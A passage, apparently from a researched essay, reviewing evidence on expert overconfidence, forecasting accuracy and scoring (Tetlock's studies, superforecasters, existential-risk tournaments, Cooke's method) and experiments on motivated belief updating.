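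CFA Institute's *What Do Experts Really Know?* (2024) mentions a study in which doctors were about 70% confident in their diagnoses of difficult cases but got only 5.8% of them right. Most patients are presumably easier to diagnose, so this 64-point gap doesn't describe everyday practice. But doctors most need to doubt themselves when a case is difficult, and a doctor who feels 70% sure may not ask for a second opinion.

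### How much experts say they know

According to an old idea, the more people know, the more they realise they don't know. If so, training should make people humbler about their own subject. Hansson, Buratti and Allwood (2017) tested this in *Experts’ and Novices’ Perception of Ignorance and Knowledge in Different Research Disciplines*, using two surveys at Swedish universities. They compared 380 people with doctorates in history, medicine, physics or psychology with 401 students who had studied one of these subjects for a year on average.

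Both groups estimated how much they knew of everything there is to know in various parts of their discipline, including things nobody has discovered yet. They also estimated how much of it anyone knows. The first survey asked people how much they didn't know and the second asked how much they did, but the table gives both as knowledge.

| Share of everything there is to know | Experts, first survey | Students, first survey | Experts, second survey | Students, second survey |
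|---|---|---|---|---|
| What I know in my own discipline | 29.7% | 18.8% | 25.9% | 16.2% |
| What anyone knows in my own discipline | 47.9% | 42.9% | 44.6% | 47.6% |
| What I know in other disciplines | 12.0% | 10.0% | 8.3% | 9.2% |

The experts said they knew more of their own discipline than the students did, which is surely true. But the two groups gave similar estimates of how much anyone knows, so the experts didn't think more was unknown than the students did.

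Hansson and colleagues didn't test anyone's knowledge, but the figures are hard to believe if people meant them literally. Averaged over 18 subfields, dividing the first row by the second implies that a typical expert knows about 60% of everything anyone knows in the discipline, and a typical student more than a third. More likely, people were using the scale to say "a fair amount" or "not much", so the comparison between groups is more informative than the percentages.

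The way researchers ask for a self-rating can also change the rating experts give. Baltes and Diehl (2018), in *Towards a Theory of Software Development Expertise*, asked software developers to rate their expertise in the programming language Java twice, first on a plain scale from "novice" to "expert" and later with a description of each stage. A group of 86 veterans, with 34 years of programming experience on average, tended to rate themselves a little higher the second time. A group of 127 active Java developers showed no clear change.

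Baltes and Diehl suggest that the veterans may have been highly skilled and had at first underrated themselves, as in the Dunning–Kruger effect. But the typical veteran had only a year and a half of Java experience, compared with six years for the active Java developers. The descriptions may instead have made the veterans think of their general skill as programmers. There was no test of skill, so it isn't clear which of their ratings was more accurate.

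### Experts outside their field

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) uses the title phrase to mean judging matters outside one's field of expertise. In *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, Ballantyne and Dunning (2018) give the example of Linus Pauling, a Nobel-winning chemist who promoted health benefits of vitamin C that medical experts denied. Dinerstein adds Kary Mullis, who won a Nobel Prize for a method of copying DNA and did not believe that HIV causes AIDS. Such examples can't show how common the problem is, because nobody keeps a list of laureates who stayed within their field or were correct about matters outside it.

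In the Swedish surveys, people with doctorates rated their knowledge of other disciplines no higher than students did, which gives some reason to doubt that experts' confidence usually spreads to other subjects. But a physicist who admits on a questionnaire that he knows little about history may still speak confidently about it when asked. Experts may also be at greater risk of overconfidence near their own field, where an unfamiliar problem looks like a familiar one.

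Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, offers a theory of such mistakes and also applies it to AI systems that pass questions to specialised components. On this theory, experts see a familiar pattern in a problem that looks like those in their own field but has different causes. Recognising the pattern feels the same as being right, so they have no reason to check. Other people's respect for their expertise also helps keep them confident. An epidemiologist might hear that bank failures spread by "contagion" and treat them like an infection, but a bank, unlike a patient with a virus, can fail because its customers expect it to.

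If Mars is right, experts should do worse on these look-alike problems than people with no relevant training. Researchers could test that directly, but the paper presents no new data. The theory also allows for more than one cause of the experts' confidence. Much of it could be habit, but an expert who is used to having an audience may also enjoy being asked.

Ballantyne concludes that people should be more modest about matters outside their expertise. In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith asks who gets to define a field's boundaries. If economists could dismiss every outside critic as a trespasser, they would never have to answer criticism of economics. Outsiders can also sometimes find a mistake without knowing the field. Ballantyne notes that Socrates often exposed contradictions in what people said, and that recognising an inconsistency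 may take no special expertise.

Another objection concerns fields that may not deserve deference. Ballantyne accepts that astrologers have evidence and skills he lacks, but thinks he can dismiss their claims because their methods are unreliable. The LessWrong forum post *on epistemic trespassing and intellectual modesty* argues that this reason would convince only people who already reject astrology. A psychologist could use the same reasoning to dismiss religion or critical theory as cognitive bias or status-seeking. Mitchell and Tetlock criticise some psychologists for this kind of confidence.

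Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that people with relevant skills and evidence can defend their trespassing into other fields more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they say these people also need a good sense of how and to whom to defer, which includes taking the field's existing debates very seriously. A statistician can check the calculations in a medical trial, but she may need a doctor to tell her whether the trial measured the right outcome, and she has to realise that she needs to ask.

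## Expert forecasts checked against what happened

Forecasting is a harder test of a claim to be informed than the quizzes on which trained experts usually beat laypeople. A forecaster can't have learned the answer as a student, and she can't check it with someone who knows, as a statistician who ventures into medicine can check with a doctor. Her colleagues don't know the answer either, however highly they think of her. If she turns out to be wrong, she can't blame an examiner's outdated views.

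Forecasting tests only part of what an informed person might know. A historian can understand why the Soviet Union fell and have little idea what Russia will do next year. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), Tetlock, the psychologist who helped propose epistemic parity, says political experts are very good at posing questions and imagining possible futures but not very good at forecasting. Still, opinions about policy usually contain a forecast. Someone who wants the central bank to cut interest rates is predicting what will happen if it does.

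Many such predictions are too vague to check. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean anything from a 10% to a 90% chance. Researchers therefore ask forecasters for a numerical probability that a clearly defined event will happen by a given date.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a woman gives each of ten events a 90% chance, and seven of them happen. She scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, on each of the seven and (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81, on each of the other three:

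| Forecast for every event | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average when 7 in 10 happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

She does no better than someone who knows nothing and always says 50%. If she had said 70%, she would have done better than that person. Her figures are realistic, since Tetlock says that when the political experts he studied were 90% confident of something, it happened about 70% of the time.

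People can't expect to improve their score by saying something they don't believe. If someone thinks an event has probability *p* but says *f*, the score she should expect is:

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term on the right is zero only if she says what she believes, and she can't do anything about the second.

The score also rewards resolution, the ability to tell likelier events from less likely ones. Suppose a forecaster says 90% for half of a set of events and 50% for the other half. If he is perfectly calibrated on both, he scores 0.17. Overall, 70% of the events happen, so someone who said 70% for all of them would be just as well calibrated, but would get a worse score of 0.21.

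Some researchers add the squared errors for the event happening and for it not happening, which doubles all these figures. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a large US tournament used this version, in which always saying 50% scores 0.50.

### Two decades of political forecasts

In the mid-1980s Tetlock began collecting forecasts from people whose work involved commenting on politics or economics. By the time he published *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005, he had about 29,000 predictions from 284 of them. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. For most questions they divided the probability among three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.

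Tetlock compared the experts' forecasts with several others. The simplest came from a "chimp" that gave each outcome a one-third chance, and the average expert was only slightly more accurate than that. A rule that predicted more of the same did slightly better than the average expert, and formal statistical models did much better. But a group of Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts. Collins says people rarely mention this result when they cite the book.

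Experts were no more accurate inside their speciality than outside it. Menand's New Yorker review, *Everybody's an Expert*, quotes Tetlock as seeing no reason to think contributors to top journals read emerging situations better than "attentive readers of the New York Times". Together with the undergraduates' poor results, this suggests that some knowledge helps a great deal, but additional knowledge soon stops helping. If so, the people with informed opinions about where politics is heading are a minority, but a much larger one than the specialists. However, the undergraduates may not have tried very hard, and they don't represent the general public well.

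Fame was no better a guide to accuracy than speciality. CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) reports that more famous experts made worse forecasts, and that fame was the only consistent difference between the experts. LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment* describes a correlation between media prominence and overconfidence. Fame may make people more confident, as Hanson suspects prestige does in general. Tetlock's explanation is that the media choose people who already sound confident. A producer choosing between two experts on Saudi Arabia will invite one who predicts a coup over one who thinks little is likely to change.

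In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner say that accuracy depended on how the experts thought, so CNN Money is wrong that fame was the only difference. "Hedgehogs" applied one big idea to many subjects and often called things certain or impossible. "Foxes" drew on many sources and were less sure of themselves. The hedgehogs did much worse than random guessing, while the foxes beat random guessing and sometimes the rule of predicting more of the same, though not by much.

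The two kinds of expert also reacted differently to results. Suppose an expert is 80% sure that her view of a country is right. She gives the government a 90% chance of winning an election if her view is right and a 30% chance if a rival view is right. By the rules of probability, she should be 92% sure of her view if the government wins and 36% sure if it loses. Tetlock compared how much experts changed their confidence with how much they should have changed it under this kind of calculation. The last two columns show his averages applied to her case.

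| Result | Should move to | Average hedgehog | Average fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government wins | 92% | 90% (80% of the way) | 87% (60% of the way) |
| Government loses | 36% | 72% (19% of the way) | 54% (59% of the way) |

Foxes changed their beliefs too little whether the news was good or bad. Hedgehogs accepted most of the good news and very little of the bad, as we would expect if they wanted to be right. Strong prior beliefs don't explain this pattern, because the calculation already includes them. The hedgehogs said that their failed predictions had nearly come true, or that something nobody could have foreseen had prevented them from coming true. Some of these excuses may have been sound, but Collins says almost nobody who claimed a near miss accepted that a rival's failed forecast might have been one too.

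### How hard the questions were

The economist Bryan Caplan, in Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005), objects that Tetlock left out questions that experts would have found too easy, such as whether inflation in a rich country would reach a million per cent. He concludes that experts are overconfident about controversial questions, not about the core findings of their field. Collins notes that offering only three sensible outcomes helps the chimp. This is a good objection to the comparison with chance, but a weaker one to the comparison with the more-of-the-same rule, which was tested on the same questions and did better than the experts.

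Tetlock and colleagues add that the study wasn't designed to bring out the experts' best work. There was no contest with public winners, and Tetlock had promised the experts anonymity. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, he says that using the book as a reason to ignore experts on Brexit is a "somewhat dangerous misreading".

The promise of anonymity was necessary because well-known experts have little to gain from a public score. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange*, Gardner and Tetlock imagine inviting a famous columnist to compete. If he does badly, his reputation suffers. If he does fairly well, he will probably still be no better than his readers, who thought he was better than them. "Epistemic elites are smart enough to recognize a serious threat to their dominance," they write. They offer this as a hypothesis,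 and it doesn't fit well with self-flattery, because a columnist who avoids the contest because he expects to lose doesn't overrate his own forecasts, even if he is happy for other people to overrate them.

### Economists, finance chiefs and social scientists

Professional economic forecasters have more practice than pundits, and their forecasts are on record. Since 1968, a US survey has asked them how likely inflation, growth and other figures are to fall within various ranges. Sandy Campbell and Don Moore (of Moore and Healy) analysed 16,559 of these forecasts. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports that the forecasters were 53% confident on average but right 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right two-thirds of the time.

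This is overprecision, and it doesn't seem to come from wishful thinking about the economy. *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (Psychology & Psychiatry Journal, 2024) reports little evidence of optimism in the forecasts. But a forecaster can be pessimistic about growth and still overestimate his own judgement.

Forecasters' overconfidence depends on how far ahead they look. Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed compared forecasters' stated uncertainty with their actual errors from 1982 to 2022, and Slashdot's *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* gives his figures. For forecasts two to four quarters ahead, the errors were two to four times as large as the stated uncertainty implied. For forecasts less than three months ahead, forecasters usually expected larger errors than they made. A few shocks, such as the 2020 lockdowns, may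 explain part of the gap at longer horizons, but forecasters are supposed to allow for shocks.

Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, trace the biases to forecasters' excessive trust in their private information. Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma, in *Belief Distortions and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, also find that forecasters give too much weight to their own judgement compared with public data. A forecaster would make this mistake if he believed he saw what others miss, or if he remembered his own reasoning in detail but knew only other people's conclusions.

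Finance chiefs also tend to be overconfident in their forecasts. For years, Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey asked the chief financial officers of US companies to forecast the return on the S&P 500 share index and give a range they were 80% sure would contain it. In results published in 2013, only 36% of the returns fell inside the ranges. If the forecast errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, the ranges needed to be about 2.7 times as wide to contain 80% of the returns. Institutional Investor's *CFOs Think They Know More Than They Do* describes a follow-up in which finance chiefs were even more overconfident, though they learned somewhat from experience.

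Finance chiefs aren't unusual in giving ranges that are too narrow. *Overconfidence in probability distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues) reports that people's 90% ranges contain the truth as little as 50% of the time. *The UK public is overconfident* (Egan, 2024) cites an analysis of over 5,000 estimates from 27 panels of technical experts, on subjects from toxic chemicals to volcanoes, in which 58% of the true values fell inside the 90% ranges. Expertise therefore doesn't seem to eliminate or cause this overprecision.

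In a forecasting tournament reported in 2023, teams of social scientists predicted monthly changes in political polarisation, life satisfaction, racial bias and other social measures in the United States over the following year. On average, they were no more accurate than simple statistical rules or the combined guesses of members of the public. Teams did better if they had expertise in the subject, used simple models and based their predictions on past data. The finding about expertise differs from Tetlock's, perhaps because someone who studies polarisation knows how slowly it usually changes.

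### Forecasters who know how much they know

Some people are well calibrated. When weather forecasters are highly confident that it will rain, it usually does, and Egan says expert bridge players are nearly perfect at judging their chances. He also mentions a 2002 review in which economists were better calibrated than doctors, stockbrokers and sports commentators. Economists could be better calibrated than these groups and still be as overprecise as Campbell and Moore found.

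Tetlock's second large study showed that people can also forecast politics well. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament on questions such as whether a country's leader would lose power by a certain date. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers' team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and won. Tetlock and colleagues report that its best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. Counting every day inflates that figure, because many questions become easy as the deadline approaches. The method also beat the simple average of untrained volunteers working alone by 60%, which is a better measure of its performance.

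The researchers had randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions, so they could estimate what helped. Training in avoiding common biases improved accuracy by about 10%, and working in teams or trading in prediction markets added about as much. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2016) found that participants were overconfident by only about 3 percentage points, and by about 1 point if they were trained and worked in a team.

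Each year the researchers also put the top 2% of forecasters into elite teams and called them "superforecasters". Some of the experts they consulted expected this to fail. If the top 2% had mostly been lucky, their scores should have worsened the following year through regression to the mean, but they didn't. Working with other good forecasters and having a title to live up to may have helped, and Tetlock and colleagues say they hadn't yet separated those effects from talent. Even so, the superforecasters are the best evidence in this literature that a small group can know more than others about a broad subject. The researchers also chose them by their scores, not by how informed they said they were.

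Their skill has limits. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of how well AI systems would do on standard tests. Both superforecasters and AI experts underestimated the progress, and one group of superforecasters underestimated it the most.

### When two groups both claim to be informed

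In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a US research group, gathered 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and others were superforecasters. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes them as two groups with "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future". The participants made forecasts and then debated them for months, and those who persuaded others earned money.

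The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a lesser catastrophe, the figures were 20% and 9%. Few participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views and had little risk of being embarrassed by events soon. The researchers support this explanation with their finding that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

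That pattern also has an innocent explanation. Someone may believe that AI will be harmless until it becomes very powerful, and so expect little harm soon but a lot later. Participants also blamed the format. One commented under the announcement that he had never had a mind-changing conversation in a comment thread, and another said that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. A commenter pointed out that 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the specialists who stayed may not have been typical of their fields.

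By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual superforecasters and specialists failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

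The two groups had equal scores but made different mistakes. Both underestimated how well AI would do, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI systems achieved on three tests, and to an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

| What AI systems achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
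|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters were more accurate than the specialists on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. It looks as if the superforecasters generally expected less change than the specialists did, which made them more accurate on climate technology and less accurate on AI.

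The scores don't show who was right about extinction, because people who did well on the 38 questions were no more or less worried about the long run than people who did badly. There may be too few questions to identify the best forecasters, especially since several were about much the same thing. Skill at forecasting three years ahead may also be weak evidence of skill at forecasting eighty years ahead. Neither group has shown that it knows more than the other about 2100, though both have shown that they know more than the public about the near future.

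### Why feedback matters

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when an expert's intuition can be trusted. Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement, and Klein had studied the skill of experts such as fire commanders. They agreed that the expert's surroundings must be regular enough to contain reliable clues, and that the expert must have had a long time to learn them, with prompt and clear feedback. They also agreed that an expert's feeling of confidence isn't enough to show that these conditions hold.

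A weather forecaster who gives a chance of rain every day finds out the next day whether it rained, and over 20 years she gets about 7,300 results. An economist who forecasts growth a year ahead every quarter gets 80, and the periods they cover overlap, so one recession can spoil several forecasts at once. A foreign-policy commentator may see only a few crises in his whole career like the one he is discussing. If his predictions are vague, he may never learn that any of them failed.

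*Vox Peritorum* (Grüning and Krueger, 2022) uses psychologist Robin Hogarth's terms for this difference. In a "kind" environment, where feedback is quick and accurate, confident people tend to be right. In a "wicked" one, where feedback is late, noisy or hard to get, confidence is no guide to accuracy. This could explain how a sincere person comes to overrate his judgement without wanting to, since a commentator in a wicked environment has no record to check it against.

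However, events that provide quick feedback are often easier to predict. Tomorrow's weather is more predictable than next year's inflation, whoever is forecasting. The economists in Campbell and Moore's data also received regular feedback and remained overprecise, so feedback alone may not be enough. The Good Judgment Project's training experiments are better evidence that people can learn to forecast, because the researchers assigned the training at random. The experiments don't show how much being scored contributed, since everyone was scored.

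People can sometimes create feedback where none exists. Harford (2026), in *Experts know less than they like to think*, recalls that during the Covid pandemic some experts warned that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, was too dangerous even to test on patients. After a randomised trial in 2020 showed that it greatly helped those on ventilators, one doctor told Harford that the result was simple common sense. Without the trial, both sides could have gone on treating patients for years, each believing that experience had proved them right.

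### Giving more weight to experts who pass a test

People often need expert estimates of something they can't wait to observe, such as the chance that a dam will fail. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a way to decide how much weight to give each expert's estimate. Along with the questions of interest, he asks the experts about ten or so quantities in their field whose true values he knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that she is 90% sure contains the true value.

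This divides the possible answers into four bands: below her range, in its lower part, in its upper part and above it. If she is well calibrated, 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values should fall in these bands in the long run. Cooke measures how far her results depart from that:

Mismatch = 2 × (number of questions) × sum over the bands of *s* × ln(*s* / *p*)

Here *s* is the share of true values that fell in a band and *p* is the share that should have. Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, have a mismatch between *s* and *p* at least as large as hers.

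Suppose two engineers each answer ten test questions. The first engineer has 1, 4, 4 and 1 true values in the four bands, so her ranges contained eight of the ten. The second has 3, 2, 2 and 3, so his contained only four.

| | First engineer | Second engineer |
|---|---|---|
| True values inside the 90% range | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Mismatch | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.002 |

An expert could avoid a very low score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ones. If the two engineers' ranges are equally narrow, the first gets more than 400 times the weight of the second. Cooke often gives no weight to experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off. Seniority and self-confidence don't affect the weight, which makes sense because peers' ratings predicted accuracy poorly in the workshops that Burgman and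 colleagues ran.

In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke checked the method on 33 sets of expert estimates, calculating the weights from some of the test questions and trying them on the rest. The weighted estimates beat a simple average of the experts in 26 of the 33. But with only ten test questions, a good expert can lose nearly all her influence through bad luck. The test questions also have to draw on the same knowledge as the real ones. Engineers assessing a dam can write questions about how other dams have behaved. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes human extinction as a subject with slow feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes, so it is hard to see what the test questions would be.

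## Experiments and records that test for a motive

A gap between confidence and accuracy isn't enough to show a motive. Benoît and Dubra's drivers rank themselves above average by sound reasoning, and a commentator who never gets clear feedback may not know how often he is wrong. If a motive is the cause, the error should grow when a person's self-image or status is at stake and shrink when neither is. The warning about fake biology terms was one attempt to vary the stakes, but it tested only the wish to impress others.

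### Good news and bad news about oneself

Suppose a man thinks there is a 50% chance that he scored in the top half on an intelligence test. He then gets two signals, each right 75% of the time. One indicates that he is in the top half and the other that he is in the bottom half. They are equally strong, so they should cancel out and leave him at 50%.

Economists measure how far people depart from this with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

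New log-odds = old log-odds ± weight × ln(0.75 / 0.25)

The sign is plus for a good signal and minus for a bad one. The rules of probability require a weight of 1.

| Weight on good news | Weight on bad news | After one good signal | After one of each | After three of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| ½ | ½ | 63% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | ½ | 75% | 63% | 84% |

The person in the second row is "conservative", meaning that he reacts too little to all news. The person in the third row updates asymmetrically. After three signals of each kind he is 84% sure that he is in the top half, although together the signals gave no evidence either way.

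Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, gave people information about their intelligence and looks. Those who got good news changed their beliefs roughly as they should have. Those who got bad news took too little account of its strength, reacted less predictably and were averse to learning more. Möbius and colleagues (2022), in *Managing Self-Confidence*, found that people gave much more weight to positive feedback about their abilities than to negative feedback, and too little weight to both.

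Each team also ran a version that didn't involve anyone's ego. In that version, Eil and Rao found no difference in how people responded to good and bad signals, and Möbius and colleagues found that both biases were much weaker. People who are merely bad at probability should make the same mistakes in both versions, so this comparison is the main reason to suspect a motive.

Other researchers have looked for the asymmetry and not found it. Buser, Gerhards and van der Weele (2018), in *Responsiveness to feedback as a personal trait*, tested 297 students at a Danish university on word puzzles, sums and patterns. After each task, the students estimated their chance of being in the top half of a group of eight. They then saw six coloured balls, one at a time, and revised their estimate after each. Each ball had a 70% chance of being black if the student was in the top half, and a 30% chance if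 not.

Over all the tasks, the students gave black balls a weight of 0.36 and red ones 0.25. This asymmetry is small. Starting from 50%, weights like these would leave someone's estimate only about 2 points too high after one ball of each colour. When the researchers dropped every task in which a student had moved in the wrong direction even once, both weights came to 0.40.

It isn't clear that they should have dropped those tasks. A student who becomes more confident after seeing a red ball may have misunderstood the instructions, but moves in the wrong direction were about twice as common after red balls as after black ones, and Buser and colleagues themselves suspect that self-serving motives partly explain them. The exclusion also removed more than half of the data. But students left their confidence unchanged more often after good news than after bad, which isn't what one would expect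 of people protecting their pride.

The students were more confident from the start at tasks they considered relevant to their field of study, even when the researchers adjusted for their scores. A motive could explain this, since a mathematician has more reason to want to be good at sums than at anagrams. But people also choose subjects they believe they are good at, so the confidence may have come first. And because the researchers asked about relevance at the end, some students may have called a task relevant because they thought they had done well on it.

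There was also weak evidence that students reacted less to all feedback, good and bad, on the tasks they considered relevant. An experiment in which people's self-image was not at stake suggests another possible explanation. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (Chan, Charness and colleagues, 2025), people saw a grid of black and white squares for either a quarter of a second or up to 30 seconds, then received a clue to the colour of a square drawn from it. Those who had seen the grid for longer were surer of their first estimate and gave the clue less weight. A student who has done sums all her life may likewise be surer of where she stands, and so give less weight to feedback from a coloured ball, without feeling any need to protect her self-image.

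### Why the results disagree

Buser and colleagues list several other teams that found no asymmetry, and some that found people giving more weight to bad news. Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, calls the evidence mixed and describes two experiments that might have explained the disagreement. In Drobner's experiment, people updated optimistically when they didn't expect to learn the truth straight away, and neutrally when they did. That fits Kunda's argument that people believe what they like only as far as they can defend it. In the other, Hu and Papadokonstantaki varied how much people knew about the accuracy of their feedback. The asymmetry was strongest when people knew the accuracy exactly and vanished when it was ambiguous, even though ambiguous feedback should be easier to explain away.

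Distrust of the source complicates all these experiments. Suppose a woman is 80% sure that she is in the top half. She takes a test that is equally likely to be 90% accurate or no better than a coin toss. She should become 60% sure that the test is the accurate kind if it puts her in the top half, but only 34% sure if it puts her in the bottom half. To an observer, she would seem to trust the test less because she disliked the result.

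*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) develops a general version of this argument, in which people who reason correctly but are unsure of a source's quality show a form of confirmation bias. Experimenters try to avoid this problem by telling people how accurate the signals are. That may not be enough. In one experiment the paper cites, 95% of people behaved as if they didn't completely trust what they knew about the source.

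### What people remember a month later

A person may accept bad news when he hears it and forget it later. Zimmermann (2019), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, gave people ten pattern puzzles of the kind used in intelligence tests and placed each person in a group of ten. They learned whether they had done better or worse than three other members of the group. Because the three were chosen at random, people with the same rank could get quite different news.

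When Zimmermann asked people for their beliefs immediately or 15 minutes after feedback, they had adjusted in the right direction, with little sign of asymmetry between good and bad news. Among others he asked a month later, good news still had its full effect, but the effect of bad news had largely faded. He asked another group to recall the feedback itself after a month, and those who had received bad news remembered it less accurately.

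A pundit may keep a high opinion of his forecasts by admitting a mistake on the day and no longer recalling it a few weeks later. *Selective Memory Equilibrium* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2024) shows that a person who remembers good results better than bad ones can, in the long run, behave just like someone whose overconfidence no evidence could change. It also cites a finding that investors are more likely to remember the shares on which they made money.

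When Zimmermann told participants in advance that he would ask about their rank in a month and pay for accuracy, bad news kept more of its effect. Participants also recalled the feedback better when he offered a large, unannounced payment for recalling it. He concludes that they had suppressed the bad news and could retrieve it when the payment was large enough.

But people may also go over pleasant memories more often because they enjoy it. In his work on reminiscing, Conlon points out that remembering something once makes it easier to remember again, so people would remember good news longer even if they weren't trying to protect a belief. Zimmermann's payments also fit this account, because advance notice gives people a reason to rehearse bad news and a large reward gives them a reason to search their memories harder. People would still end up with an inflated view of themselves by doing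 what feels good, but they would be seeking the enjoyment of remembering rather than a flattering conclusion.

Not every experiment with a delay points to a motive. In *A (dynamic) investigation of stereotypes, belief‐updating, and behavior*, Coffman, Ugalde Araya and Zafar gave men and women feedback on verbal and mathematical tests. Men were more optimistic than women before the feedback, especially in maths, and much of that gap remained a week later, particularly among people who had received bad news. The researchers say motivated reasoning doesn't explain their results well.

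### Messages that contain no information

In *The Fake News Effect*, the economist Michael Thaler (2022) avoided the dispute over how much people should have changed their beliefs by giving them messages from which they should have learned nothing.

Suppose a woman has answered a set of questions and has to guess how many of 100 earlier participants she beat. She guesses 60, which she thinks is as likely to be too low as too high. She then reads a message that she beat more than 60. The message comes either from "True News", which is always right, or from "Fake News", which is always wrong, and she has to estimate the chance that it came from True News.

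She has said there is a 50% chance that she beat more than 60 people. True News would send the message that she did if it were true, and Fake News would send it if it were false, so by her estimate both are equally likely to send it. The message therefore gives her no evidence about which source it came from, and she should trust it exactly as much as she would have trusted the opposite message. If she trusts it more, neither her earlier beliefs nor a general reluctance to change her mind can explain why.

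Thaler ran the test online with 987 Americans. On nine political topics, such as crime under President Obama, participants thought a message 9 percentage points more likely to be true when it suited their party. They also trusted messages saying they had done better than they guessed more than messages saying they had done worse. This second effect came from men, while women on average trusted both kinds of message equally.

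One weakness of the design is that people whose first guesses are too modest have good reason to find "you did better" more believable. Thaler paid people for accurate guesses, but most of his checks against misreporting concern the political questions. For modesty to explain the self-ranking result, it would have to be mainly a male habit, which seems unlikely because women usually rate themselves lower than men do.

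Alternatively, people may say what they would like to be true without believing it. Thaler let half of the participants revise their political guesses after the message, and they moved more often towards their party's side. Someone who had already slanted the first guess for show would have no reason to slant it further. The same participants also gave ranges that should have contained the right answer half the time. The ranges contained it less often than that, especially among strong partisans, so Thaler suggests that motivated reasoning can produce overprecision as well as bias.

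Thaler (2022), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, tested whether people simply favour good news. The study used the same method on topics such as infant mortality and the survival of children with leukaemia, where almost everyone hopes for the same answer but nobody's reputation depends on it. Over 1,500 people took part in two experiments. The table shows how much more they trusted the welcome message than the unwelcome one, with the range within the margin of error.

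| Subject of the message | Extra trust in the welcome message | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| The state of the world | −0.2 points | −1.6 to 1.2 |
| Their political party's positions | 5.3 points | 3.7 to 6.9 |
| Their own performance | 8.5 points | 3.2 to 13.8 |

The estimate for people's own performance is the least precise of the three but clearly above zero, while the estimate for the state of the world is precise and close to zero. So it seems that people don't believe something merely because they would be happier if it were true, and that it also has to concern them or their side.

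People filling in an online questionnaire may care too little about leukaemia statistics to form biased beliefs about them. Thaler surveyed a further 470 people, and most expected good news of all three kinds to make people happier. Most also expected others to be biased about their party and their own performance, but not about good news in general. These predictions matched his results. However, saying that a statistic would make people happier doesn't show that it would matter to them as much as their own score.

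### Who is most easily swayed

A September 2026 experiment on people who have more than one explanation for the same event suggests that a preference affects some ways of reasoning much more than others.

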